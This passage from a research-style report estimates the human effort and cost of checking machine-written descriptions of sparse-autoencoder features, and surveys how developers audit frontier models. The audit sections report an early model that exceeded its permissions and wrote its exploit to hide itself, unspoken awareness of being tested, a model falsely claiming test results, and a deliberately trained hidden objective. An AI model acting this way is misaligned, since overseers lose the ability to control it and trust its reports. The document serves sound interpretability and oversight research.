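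The order in which people see the evidence may also matter. Two of the experts looked at a feature's examples before reading the machine's descriptions. The third read the descriptions first, searched the examples for a match, and later had to reverse three decisions. Three reversals by one person are weak evidence, but they suggest that reviewers should form an opinion from the examples first. This takes longer than approving a machine's description.

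## Checking machine descriptions by sampling

At nine minutes per description, as in the crowdsourcing study, one person would need about 900 years of full-time work to check the 12 million live features of Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary. Few auditors need to check them all. The number of checks depends on whether the auditor wants to estimate how often the descriptions are wrong, guarantee that every one is accurate, or find a handful of dangerous features. A "check" here means a human verdict on whether one description is accurate, and reaching that verdict may take hundreds of judgements.

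### The average error rate

To estimate the share of wrong descriptions, the auditor draws n features at random, checks each one and counts the failures. The formula from the first section, which follows from Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number she needs, with n now counting features instead of examples:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

A margin of three percentage points at 95% confidence requires about 2,050 checks. The formula doesn't include the size of the dictionary, so a larger dictionary needs no more checks, just as an opinion poll needs no more respondents in a large country than in a small one. At $2.16 and nine minutes each, 2,050 checks cost about $4,400 and take 307 hours. The approximation pollsters use gives a lower figure, at most 1,067.

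An auditor who only wants the average accuracy of individual predictions can draw a new feature for each judgement. This takes 2,050 judgements, compared with 1.1 million to check 2,050 features in full. But the average would be the same for a dictionary in which every description is right 90% of the time and one in which a tenth of the descriptions are always wrong and the rest are always right.

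Even a precise error rate doesn't show which descriptions are wrong. If the rate is 10% across 12 million descriptions, the auditor still has about 1.2 million unidentified errors.

### Every description

Checking a random sample can't guarantee that every description is correct. If exactly one of N descriptions is wrong, a random sample of n includes it with probability n/N, so the auditor has to check 95% of them to be 95% sure of finding it.

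The checks can also fail, so the auditor again splits δ evenly across the features and allows each check to fail with probability only δ/N. With the test that allows no mistakes, the total number of judgements is then

N · ln(N/δ) / ε

Checking 12 million features with ε at 1% and δ at 5% takes about 23 billion judgements, nearly 14 times as many as checking one million features.

A weaker goal is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong descriptions among those the auditor accepts. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies this goal to SAE features using "knockoffs", synthetic features that statistically resemble the real ones but have no link of their own to the task. If many knockoffs pass a test, many real features probably passed by luck too. The paper tests whether features are relevant to a task, not whether their descriptions are true, but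 an auditor could set the same goal for descriptions. The number of mistakes she tolerates would then grow with the dictionary, so the individual tests would not need to get stricter. This removes the logarithm but not the factor N, because every accepted feature still needs a test.

### A few dangerous features

Suppose a share p of the features are dangerous, in the sense that the auditor would want to investigate them. The probability that n random draws miss them all is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). It falls to 5% when

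n = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

An auditor would need about 10.2 million random checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten dangerous features among 34 million. Never drawing the same feature twice reduces this to 8.8 million, and also leaving out dead features reduces it to about 3 million. A 95% chance of finding all ten would require checking 99.5% of the dictionary.

These figures assume that the person recognises every dangerous feature they see. If people recognise only half, the auditor needs about twice as many checks. Even at 47 seconds per feature, the pace of the experts who sorted features in DECODE, 10.2 million checks would take one person 67 years.

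| Goal, at 95% confidence | 16,000 features | 1 million | 34 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error rate, ±3 points | 2,050 checks | 2,050 | 2,050 |
| Find at least one of ten dangerous features | 4,800 checks | 300,000 | 10.2 million |
| Guarantee every description | 16,000 checks | 1 million | 34 million |
| Judgements per check for that guarantee | 1,270 | 1,680 | 2,030 |

### Correcting the machine with a human sample

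A scoring model can judge every description for about a cent each. The average of its verdicts is precise but may be biased, while human verdicts on a random sample are unbiased but less precise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ [f(xⱼ) − yⱼ]

Here f is the machine's verdict (1 if it rejects the description, 0 if it accepts) and y is the human verdict. The first term is the machine's rejection rate over N features. The second is its bias, measured on n other features that people have also checked. Subtracting the bias gives the right answer on average, however poor the machine is. The 95% confidence interval is

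θ̂ ± 1.96 √(σ²_(f−y)/n + σ²_f/N)

where σ² stands for a variance. When N is very large, the width depends almost entirely on n and on how much the machine's errors vary.

Suppose the machine rejects 30% of the descriptions in a large dictionary, and people check 1,000 others at random, with these invented results:

| | People reject | People accept |
|---|---|---|
| Machine rejects | 187 | 123 |
| Machine accepts | 23 | 667 |

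On this sample the machine rejects 31% and people reject 21%, so the machine's rate is 10 points too high. Subtracting those 10 points from the machine's 30% rejection rate for the whole dictionary gives a corrected estimate of 20%, give or take 2.3 points. The human verdicts alone would give 21%, give or take 2.5 points.

The improvement is small because the machine's mistakes add noise. *PPI++* (2023) reduces the noise by weighting the machine's verdicts by a number, λ, chosen to make the interval as narrow as possible. In this example λ is 0.57, and the estimate becomes 21% + 0.57 × (30% − 31%) = 20.4%, give or take 1.9 points. People working alone would need about 1,720 checks for the same precision. If the machine's verdicts were unrelated to the human ones, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the human sample.

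An older method estimates how often the machine wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects, then uses those rates to solve for the true error rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than this method in large samples. In the example, the older method gives 19.6%, plus or minus 3 points, which is less precise than the estimate from the human labels alone.

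Across Angelopoulos and colleagues' six real applications, the method saved between 15% and 60% of the human labels. One application tested whether more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, and it needed 189 labels instead of 449.

The correction requires the machine's verdicts to be independent of the human sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to train the predictor and to correct it makes confidence intervals too narrow. An auditor who improves her scoring prompt by studying human-checked features therefore needs a new set of human-checked features for the correction.

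### How much agreement is worth

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between machine and human verdicts. When machine verdicts are plentiful,

human checks with the machine / human checks without it ≈ 1 − ρ²

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives this rule and shows that no unbiased method of estimating an average can do better in large samples. If ρ² is 0.5, an auditor with unlimited machine verdicts still needs half as many human checks as an auditor with none.

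The table applies the rule to measured correlations. The top four rows come from Paulo and Belrose, who compared how accurately they and language models picked out the passage that didn't activate a feature, over 56 features. The bottom row is *C²R*'s result for predicting whether features fire.

| Machine judge | Correlation with people | Human checks still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 | 29% |
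| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 59% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.74 | 45% |

The figure for Claude is based on only 56 features, so it could be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. Newer models may do better, but human inconsistency limits the gain. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two human judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87. If that is typical, even an ideal machine would still require about 13% of the human checks.

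A machine's judgments can agree with people's often but correlate with them only weakly. Suppose 90% of descriptions are right. Each of the following machines agrees with people 90% of the time, but they save different numbers of human checks. A machine that accepts every description saves none. One that catches half of the bad descriptions and wrongly rejects an equal number of good ones saves 20%. One that catches every bad description but wrongly rejects one in nine good ones saves 44%.

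None of these machines saves half the checks. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that if a judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model it judges is right, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can save at most half the checks. In their experiments with models of the time, the saving exceeded half only when the strongest models judged a much weaker one. The theorem allows larger savings where judging is easier than the task itself, which may be true of descriptions, since comparing a description with some passages seems easier than coming up with it.

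Unstable scores also limit how much human checking can be avoided, because ρ² can't exceed the score's repeatability. Detection scores for Pythia had an intraclass correlation of 0.18 between random draws of text, so a single run of that test could reduce the number of human checks by at most 18%. Averaging over several runs would raise that limit.

### Checking where the machine is unsure

People's time is better spent on descriptions that the machine is likely to have misjudged. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, let the probability of a human check, π(x), vary from one item to the next. Their estimate is

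θ̂ = (1/N) Σ [f(xᵢ) + (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) ξᵢ/π(xᵢ)]

where ξᵢ is 1 if a person checks item i and 0 otherwise. Dividing by π(xᵢ) compensates for the uneven selection, as the weights did in the crowdsourcing study. If every feature has the same chance, the method reduces to prediction-powered inference.

Suppose the machine misjudges 2% of descriptions in an easy group that makes up four fifths of the dictionary, and 40% in the remaining, harder fifth. The best policy makes π, the chance that a human checks a description, proportional to the square root of the chance of machine error, so just over half of the human checks go to the harder fifth. The auditor then needs about 40% fewer checks than with uniform selection. In Zrnic and Candès's experiments, the method needed fewer labels than a purely human sample, with the largest reductions reaching 80% or more.

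The auditor must know where the machine is likely to be wrong. If a feature has a one-in-1,000 chance of selection and the machine is confidently wrong about it, that single error counts a thousand times when a person checks it. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports that poor uncertainty scores can lead to very noisy estimates and wide intervals. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses this by learning from data how strongly selection should depend on the machine's stated uncertainty. A simpler safeguard is to select some features at random, as *Beyond Top Activations* did with photographs.

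The relative prices of machine and human verdicts determine how many of each to buy. For uniform selection, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best share of machine-scored items to send to people:

share = √[(machine price / human price) × E/(V − E)]

where E is the average squared difference between the two verdicts and V is the variance of the human ones. In the example with 1,000 checks, E is 0.146 and V is 0.166. At 1.3 cents for a machine test and $2.16 for a human check, the auditor should send about one feature in five to people. If the machine made a third as many mistakes, one in 20 would be enough. As E approaches V, the machine stops being worth its price.

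No published study appears to have used either method on feature descriptions, but researchers use them on language models that judge other models' answers. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, rank chatbots by combining people's votes with a model's predictions of those votes. Costs fell by up to 53% in their synthetic experiments. They also prove that, as long as the model is imperfect, people must keep judging some randomly chosen comparisons for the rankings to be reliable.

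Human tests of feature descriptions are still small. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to write descriptions, three annotators each used descriptions of 50 features to pick which of two texts activated each feature. If an annotator is right on 40 of 50, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the test can detect a large difference between two methods but not a small one.

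### Screening by suspicion

Neither method makes it much easier to find ten dangerous features, because both estimate averages. For that, the auditor can have a machine flag suspicious features and send only those to people. If the machine flags a share a of the dictionary, including a share s of the dangerous features, the number of checks needed to find at least one falls from 3/p to

3a / (s p)

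Suppose a machine flags 0.1% of 34 million features, or 34,000, and these include nine of the ten dangerous ones. People would then need about 11,000 checks instead of 10.2 million. Checking all 34,000 would find all nine and take about 440 hours at 47 seconds each.

The tenth feature is still among the nearly 34 million that the machine didn't flag, and finding it by random draws would mean checking 95% of them. A clean sample of 300 unflagged features shows only that fewer than about 1% of them are dangerous, which still allows for up to 340,000. The result therefore depends on s, which the auditor can't measure by sampling the dictionary at random. She can test the screener on dangerous features she already knows about. If it flags 59 out of 59, she can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of features like those. But somebody managed to find the known features, so they are probably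 easier to spot than the unknown ones.

### Shared blind spots

Screening fails when the model that flags features makes the same mistakes as the model that described them. In the extreme case, the screener reads only the descriptions, so it has no reason to flag a feature that tracks manipulation but is described as "polite business language". A screener that reads the passages might catch the mistake, but this is less likely the more often the two models go wrong on the same features.

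If the describer and the screener each miss 10% of dangerous features and their errors are independent, both miss 1%. That share rises to 3.3% if their errors have a correlation of 0.25, and to 10% if they miss exactly the same features, because the screener then catches none of the describer's mistakes.

The error correlation of 0.25 comes from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which tested pairs of 15 open-weight models, from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on whether fixed claims were true. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation but did not eliminate shared errors. The study also tried probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity instead of its answer. Probes reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. This improvement came from greater accuracy, since the probes' errors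 were slightly more correlated, at 0.28.

Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors also overlap more between more capable models, after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. A stronger screener overlooks fewer features, but a larger share of its oversights may match the describer's. All three studies used claims or exam-style questions, and nobody seems to have measured the overlap for feature descriptions.

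The problem could be larger when the describer and the screener work from the same stored passages, as they often do. The remedy is the same as for a panel of people who all read one dataset: add text from other sources, preferably including conversations written to provoke deception.

Auditors can detect some shared errors without human verdicts. The 2026 study of shared error pairs each claim with its opposite. One of the two claims must be false, so two models that accept both share a mistake. An auditor could ask two screening models whether a feature responds to deception and, separately, whether it does not. This would expose models that accept every claim, but it would miss two models that consistently and wrongly answer that the feature does not respond to deception.

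## Total human effort for models of different sizes

In *Beyond Top Activations*, a check of one description took 540 judgements and cost $2.16. Multiplying those figures by the number of features gives a first estimate of the effort for a whole dictionary. The totals below are original calculations, and nobody has tested them against a complete audit. They assume that:

- each check uses 180 examples, with three people judging each one
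- a judgement takes four seconds
- people make every judgement, with no help from machines
- a person works 2,000 hours a year
- fixed costs, such as training the SAE and recruiting raters, are zero.

The $2.16 price is based on crowd workers looking for everyday concepts in photographs, which takes about one second per judgement. Reading a 32-token passage takes about six seconds, so this estimate uses four seconds per judgement as a compromise between pictures and text. At that rate, a check takes 36 minutes. A million checks require 540 million judgements, or 300 years of full-time work for one person.

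The price and the time don't quite match. The dollar figures in the first table use the measured price of $2.16 per check. At the same hourly pay, a check would cost four times as much, or $8.64, if each judgement took four seconds, so an auditor working with text would need to multiply the table's dollar figures by about four.

| Features in the dictionary | One check per feature | Average error rate, ±3 points | Search for ten dangerous features |
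|---|---|---|---|
| 132,000 (GPT-2) | $285,000; 40 years | $4,400; 0.6 years | $85,000; 12 years |
| 16 million (GPT-4) | $35 million; 4,800 years | $4,400; 0.6 years | $10 million; 1,400 years |
| 34 million (Claude 3 Sonnet) | $73 million; 10,200 years | $4,400; 0.6 years | $22 million; 3,100 years |
| 1 billion (hypothetical) | $2.2 billion; 300,000 years | $4,400; 0.6 years | $650 million; 90,000 years |

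Checking each of 34 million features once would take about 18 billion judgements and 20 million hours. Leaving out the dead features would reduce the work to about 3,500 person-years, at a cost of about $25 million. The auditor would still have only a rough score for each description.

The search column shows the effort needed for a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the ten dangerous features at random. These figures are probably too high, because someone looking for danger may only need to glance at each feature's examples. At the pace of the experts in DECODE, searching the 34-million-feature dictionary would take 67 years instead of 3,100.

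The search gets harder in larger dictionaries only because the table uses the same number of dangerous features, ten, for every dictionary. If the billion-feature dictionary had the same proportion of dangerous features as the 34-million-feature one, it would contain about 294, and finding at least one would take about 10 million checks in either dictionary.

### Paying experts

Oikarinen and colleagues warn that because their workers were not experts, a crowdsourced test might favour simple descriptions over those that require specialist knowledge. They suggest recruiting experts for specialised concepts. An audit for features related to fraud or weapons design would probably need such experts.

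AI developers already hire such people to write and grade training data. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about these workers, describes a copywriting job advertised at $45 an hour and up.

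The next table applies these wages to 34 million features, at four seconds per judgement. The figure for crowd workers includes Amazon's fee.

| Who judges | Hourly rate | Three people per example | One person per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | $14.40 | $294 million | $98 million |
| Copywriters | $45 | $918 million | $306 million |
| Software engineers | $120 | $2.4 billion | $816 million |
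| Physicists | $170 | $3.5 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Attorneys | $400 | $8.2 billion | $2.7 billion |

One expert per example may be enough. If three crowd workers each err 23% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 13% of the time, so a single expert who errs less than 13% of the time would be more reliable. A copywriter that accurate, at $45 an hour, would cost about the same as three crowd workers.

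Simple features, such as one that responds to plural nouns, don't need an attorney to label them. If 1% of the features required one attorney each and three crowd workers per example handled the rest, the total would be about $318 million, 8% more than with crowd workers alone. Expert wages raise the total a lot only if a large share of the features need experts.

### Which assumption matters most

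The table below starts with one check for each of 34 million features, which would take 10,200 years of work, and changes one factor at a time.

| Factor | Starting value | Low value | High value | Years of work, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 34 million | 1 million | 1.3 billion | 300 to 390,000 |
| Examples per feature | 180 | 90 | 2,030 | 5,100 to 115,000 |
| People per example | 3 | 1 | 17 | 3,400 to 58,000 |
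| Seconds per judgement | 4 | 1 | 240 | 2,550 to 612,000 |
| Share of features that people check | 100% | 0.006% | 100% | 0.6 to 10,200 |

The low value for features is the size of the smallest dictionary trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, and the high value is Olah's guess based on coffee shops and street intersections. The low value for the number of examples comes from an earlier version of the crowdsourcing study, in which Oikarinen and colleagues used 90 images and two raters per image, at $0.72 a check. The high value is the number of examples needed to guarantee that every description in the dictionary is within 1% error, using a test that allows no mistakes. Seventeen people per example is enough to keep the error of a majority vote below 1% when each person errs 23% of the time. The value of 240 seconds is the time it takes to read a 1,000-word conversation.

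The share of features that people check affects the total effort most, by a factor of about 17,000. That share depends mainly on the auditor's goal. Estimating the average error rate takes 2,050 checks, or 0.006% of the features. If a machine flagged 0.1% of the features and people fully checked each of those, the checking would take about ten years of work and cost $73,000 at the photograph price.

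The automated part of the work is comparatively cheap. At the Llama prices in Paulo and colleagues' study, describing 34 million features and testing each description by detection and fuzzing would cost about $440,000. Simple rules can also reduce the number of features people need to review. For example, EleutherAI suggests filtering out features that fire on a small set of words regardless of context, which make up a substantial portion of the features in GPT-2's early layers.

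Human judgements may add little accuracy for easy concepts. *Beyond Top Activations* reports that scores based only on SigLIP, an image model, had an error about 15% higher than the human study's. That result may not hold for concepts such as deception.

After the share, the number of features affects the total most, varying about 1,300-fold. The time per judgement varies 240-fold, but the top of that range is unrealistic for a whole dictionary because most features respond to patterns that a reader can see in a short passage. If 1% of features required reading whole conversations and the others took four seconds per judgement, the total would be about 16,200 years instead of 612,000.

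The number of judgements also depends on the descriptions, since one that combines several concepts needs judgements on each of them, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out. The fuller version of Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, used 4.66 concepts per neuron on average for ResNet-50. Checking each concept separately would raise the cost from $2.16 to about $10 per neuron.

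Changing one factor at a time misses the effect of features that are hard in several ways at once. Suppose a tenth of the features need ten times as many examples, and each of those examples takes ten times as long to judge. Each of these features then takes a hundred times as much work, which makes the total 10.9 times as large. Averaged across features, the number of examples and the time per example each rise only 1.9-fold, so multiplying the averages gives a 3.6-fold increase and underestimates the total work by a factor of three.

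### How effort grows with the number of parameters

Let P be the number of parameters in the model. If the number of features grows as P^a and the judgements per feature grow as P^b, while the other factors stay fixed, then

effort ∝ P^a × P^b = P^(a+b)

Estimates of the exponent a from published models vary. For neurons, a is 2/3, because the number of neurons grows as the square of the model's width and the number of parameters as its cube. GPT-2 and GPT-3 fit this well. For the Gemma 3 SAEs, whose dictionary widths don't vary with model size, a is only about 0.27, since the 27-billion-parameter model has 3.5 times as many SAE features as a model a hundredth of its size.

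A third value of a follows if developers spend a fixed share of each model's training compute on its SAE. When training data grows in proportion to parameters, a common rule of thumb, training compute grows as P². The compute for an SAE is roughly proportional to features × training steps × width. Width grows as P^(1/3), so features × steps grows as P^(5/3). Templeton and colleagues found that the best number of features grows slightly faster than the square root of features × steps, so a would be a little over 5/6, or 0.83. This estimate assumes that their result for one model holds for others, and it includes dead features.

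The value of b is zero if people only test descriptions that somebody else has written. If they search for an unknown direction, b is 1/3 with a margin-based method, which needs a number of judgements proportional to the width, and 1/2 under the guarantee for CAL. The table shows the factor by which the effort grows when the model becomes a hundred times larger.

| How features grow | b = 0 | b = 1/3 | b = 1/2 |
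|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of concepts (a = 0) | 1 | 4.6 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 dictionaries (a = 0.27) | 3.5 | 16 | 35 |
| Neurons (a = 0.67) | 22 | 100 | 215 |
| Fixed share of training compute (a = 0.83) | 46 | 215 | 464 |
| In proportion to parameters (a = 1) | 100 | 464 | 1,000 |

The realistic combinations lie mostly in the column for b = 0 and the row for a = 0. In a full audit, the SAE supplies the directions, so people only test descriptions and b is zero. A targeted audit may have to search for directions, but its list of concepts stays the same length, so a is zero. The human studies of image models also fit b = 0, though only over a narrow range of sizes.

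The uncertainty about how effort grows in a full audit therefore comes almost entirely from the exponent a. For a model 100 times larger, raising a from 0.27 to 1 changes the effort about 29-fold. The value of a also affects how much larger a model would have to become for its dictionary to grow from 34 million features to a billion: 29 times if a = 1, about 160 times if a = 2/3, and about 250,000 times if a = 0.27.

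Only an extreme value of b would matter more. If an auditor had to search all the rules that a network of the model's own size could compute, b would be 4/3, and auditing a model 100 times larger would take 464 times as many judgements for a single concept.

The effort needed to estimate the average error rate depends only on b, and it doesn't grow if b = 0. For the other goals, machines would have to do a growing share of the work to keep human effort constant. With a = 2/3 and b = 0, staff who can check 1% of the features in one model could, with the same effort, check only about 0.05% in a model a hundred times larger.

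### What laboratories already spend

AI developers buy human judgement on a large scale. Mercor, one of several companies that hire professionals to produce training data, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* attributes about 91% of that, or roughly $559 million, to makers of foundation models. Checking each of 34 million features once would cost about 13% of that $559 million at the photograph price, and about half of it at $8.64 a check.

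An auditor who hired professionals through such a company would also pay its margin. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, so clients pay around one and a half times the wage. With one copywriter per example, this would raise the cost of labelling 34 million features from $306 million to about $459 million. For comparison, *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

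Checking a billion features at $8.64 each would cost $8.6 billion. That is nearly as much as the $8.945 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

Spending on safety research is harder to establish. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that laboratories publish how they divide their compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's own estimate for one week, when safety work used 6% of research and development compute. If that week was typical and the entire $8.945 billion had gone on research, safety's share for the half-year would have been about $540 million. The true figure must be lower, because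 Anthropic also needs compute to serve its customers.

The checks for 34 million features would cost at least 14% of that sum at the photograph price, and more than half of it at $8.64. But compute is an imperfect measure of safety spending because it leaves out salaries. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) also reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models does, so the 6% doesn't represent its whole safety effort.

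The same article reports that Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents flags about 100,000 records of their work each week, and that people review about 50 of them. That is about 2,600 reviews a year, more than the 2,050 checks needed to estimate a dictionary's average error rate. Checking 34 million features would take about 13,000 times as many reviews as people do in a year, although a record of an agent's work may take much longer to read than a feature's examples.

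There are probably enough workers for the smaller of these full audits. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. If all of them worked on the audit full time, they could check 34 million features in about four months, but a billion would take ten years.

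## Audits of frontier models and the pace of development

Checking every feature in a 34-million-feature dictionary once would take about 10,200 years of work. Anthropic's published audits of its own models are far narrower. The auditors start from a short list of worrying concepts or from records of suspicious behaviour, and examine only the related activations.

### What Anthropic examines before a release

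Developers usually publish a system card, a report on the tests they ran, with a new model. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a targeted audit based on SAE features. The auditors listed concepts such as deception, cheating on tasks, unsafe behaviour and distress. An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts for each concept, and the auditors used these pairs to find matching features. They added features they had noticed while reading individual transcripts (records of what the model wrote and did).

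The auditors then sampled transcripts from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and flagged those in which a feature's highest activation reached the top 1% of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The auditors dropped clusters in which a feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model writing fiction, and people read only the most concerning of the rest.

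That sorting saves a lot of reading, because even a strict threshold flags many transcripts. If an auditor monitored 100 features that activated independently, 63% of ordinary transcripts would activate at least one.

In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched its file system for the grading criteria. In a separate investigation of coding sessions, an early version of the model gained permissions it was not supposed to have and wrote its exploit to disable itself after running. The model's comment in the code gave tidiness as the reason, but features for concealment and manipulation were active. Anthropic says it has not seen such cover-ups in the final version.

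The auditors also looked for signs that the model recognised it was being tested without saying so. They found awareness of being tested, mostly unspoken, in 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated audit scenarios, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In real coding sessions, the figure was about 0.3%.

A feature's description poorly predicted its effect. When the auditors amplified a feature described as "unsafe and risky code" during a hunt for login credentials, the model often refused to continue. An auditor who had read only the description might have expected the model to write more unsafe code.

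By September, a model was also doing the first reading, before human review. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, describes a Claude-based investigator that reads transcripts already flagged by behavioural monitoring. It uses a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models that describes activations in words, to look for places where the internal activity differs from what the model wrote. Claude clusters the findings, and people review the clusters.

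The card lists ten patterns, such as leaving out a caveat that the model internally represented as important. In one coding session, the model reported that its new game strategy had won "decisively" in test runs, although it could not run code. The NLA's text for that passage included "never actually ran it in the session". Anthropic concluded that none of the ten patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern.

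In describing the two pipelines, Anthropic doesn't report how many people reviewed the clusters or how long the review took, so outsiders can't work out the human effort per model. Anthropic also can't show how much the audits missed, because there is no complete list of a real model's problems to compare the findings with.

### Tracing a single prompt

Researchers can also trace how features produce one particular answer, instead of looking for suspicious features across many transcripts. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of asking Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". Researchers draw such links as an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

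In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic reported that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. At three hours each, one person working 2,000 hours a year could trace about 670 prompts. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, and says that Anthropic is working on automating the search for them.

Tracing makes more sense when the auditor already has a specific question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The auditors had rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, which could have been a sign of deception. An attribution graph showed that the model had worked out 491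 before calling the tool, and that this earlier result influenced its answer more than the tool's output did.

### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one group plants a flaw in a model and other groups try to find it without knowing what it is. The right answer is known in advance, unlike in an audit of an ordinary model.

Marks and colleagues reported the best-known blind audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained a model on invented documents about an Oxford study that supposedly listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it expected reward models to score highly.

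Four teams had up to three days to investigate. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. Some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools, according to Amodei, but they could also search the training data.

The result shows that a small team can find a planted objective within days, but a natural one would probably be harder to find. The model's training data included documents that named and explained its biases, so auditors could find both the documents and a clear internal concept, and both might be missing for a tendency that emerged by accident.

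### Models that put activations into words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers train it on cases where they know the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple changes in wording could raise or lower their oracles' scores by 10%. An oracle can also invent an answer based on the topic of the question.

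An NLA needs neither questions nor known answers. One part, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a text of a few short paragraphs. The other part, the reconstructor, sees only the text and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Both begin as copies of the model under audit, and training rewards texts from which the reconstructor can recover h. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

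FVE = 1 − average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The verbaliser first learns to imitate summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

An NLA has no dictionary of features to describe, so the auditor's effort depends on how many transcripts and tokens she examines and how many of the resulting claims she checks.

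NLA texts seem most useful as a source of hypotheses. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Its NLA texts mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

Reading every token this way is expensive. The NLA writes about 500 tokens per activation, so a 10,000-token transcript produces five million tokens of explanation. That would cost $200 at the output price of $40 per million tokens given in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), although Anthropic's internal cost is presumably lower. Sampling 50 tokens, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they measured unspoken awareness of tests, would cost $1. Their measurement needed little human labeling. Two of the researchers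 graded 186 texts by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them.

The same study gave the blind-audit model to an auditing agent, a language model that questions the target, uses interpretability tools and writes a report. Agents with an NLA could find the hidden objective without access to the training data. In a typical successful audit, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it and found NLA texts that mentioned "known reward model biases". An SAE trained on general text didn't reliably help. Two researchers graded 22 reports by hand to calibrate the automatic grader, which then scored every run.

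The agents' success depended on details that an auditor of an unfamiliar model might get wrong. For example, an NLA trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never mentioned reward models. NLAs mainly helped agents connect a bias to its cause, and didn't help them find significantly more of the individual biases.

### What a reconstruction score can miss

The main objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) is that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, not whether the text is true. A text can be good enough to recover an activation and still describe it wrongly. A library's shelf mark similarly identifies a book without describing its contents.

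Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much individual claims matter. The method changes one claim c in a text z to a false alternative and measures the drop in the reconstruction score r:

drop = r(z) − r(z with c changed)

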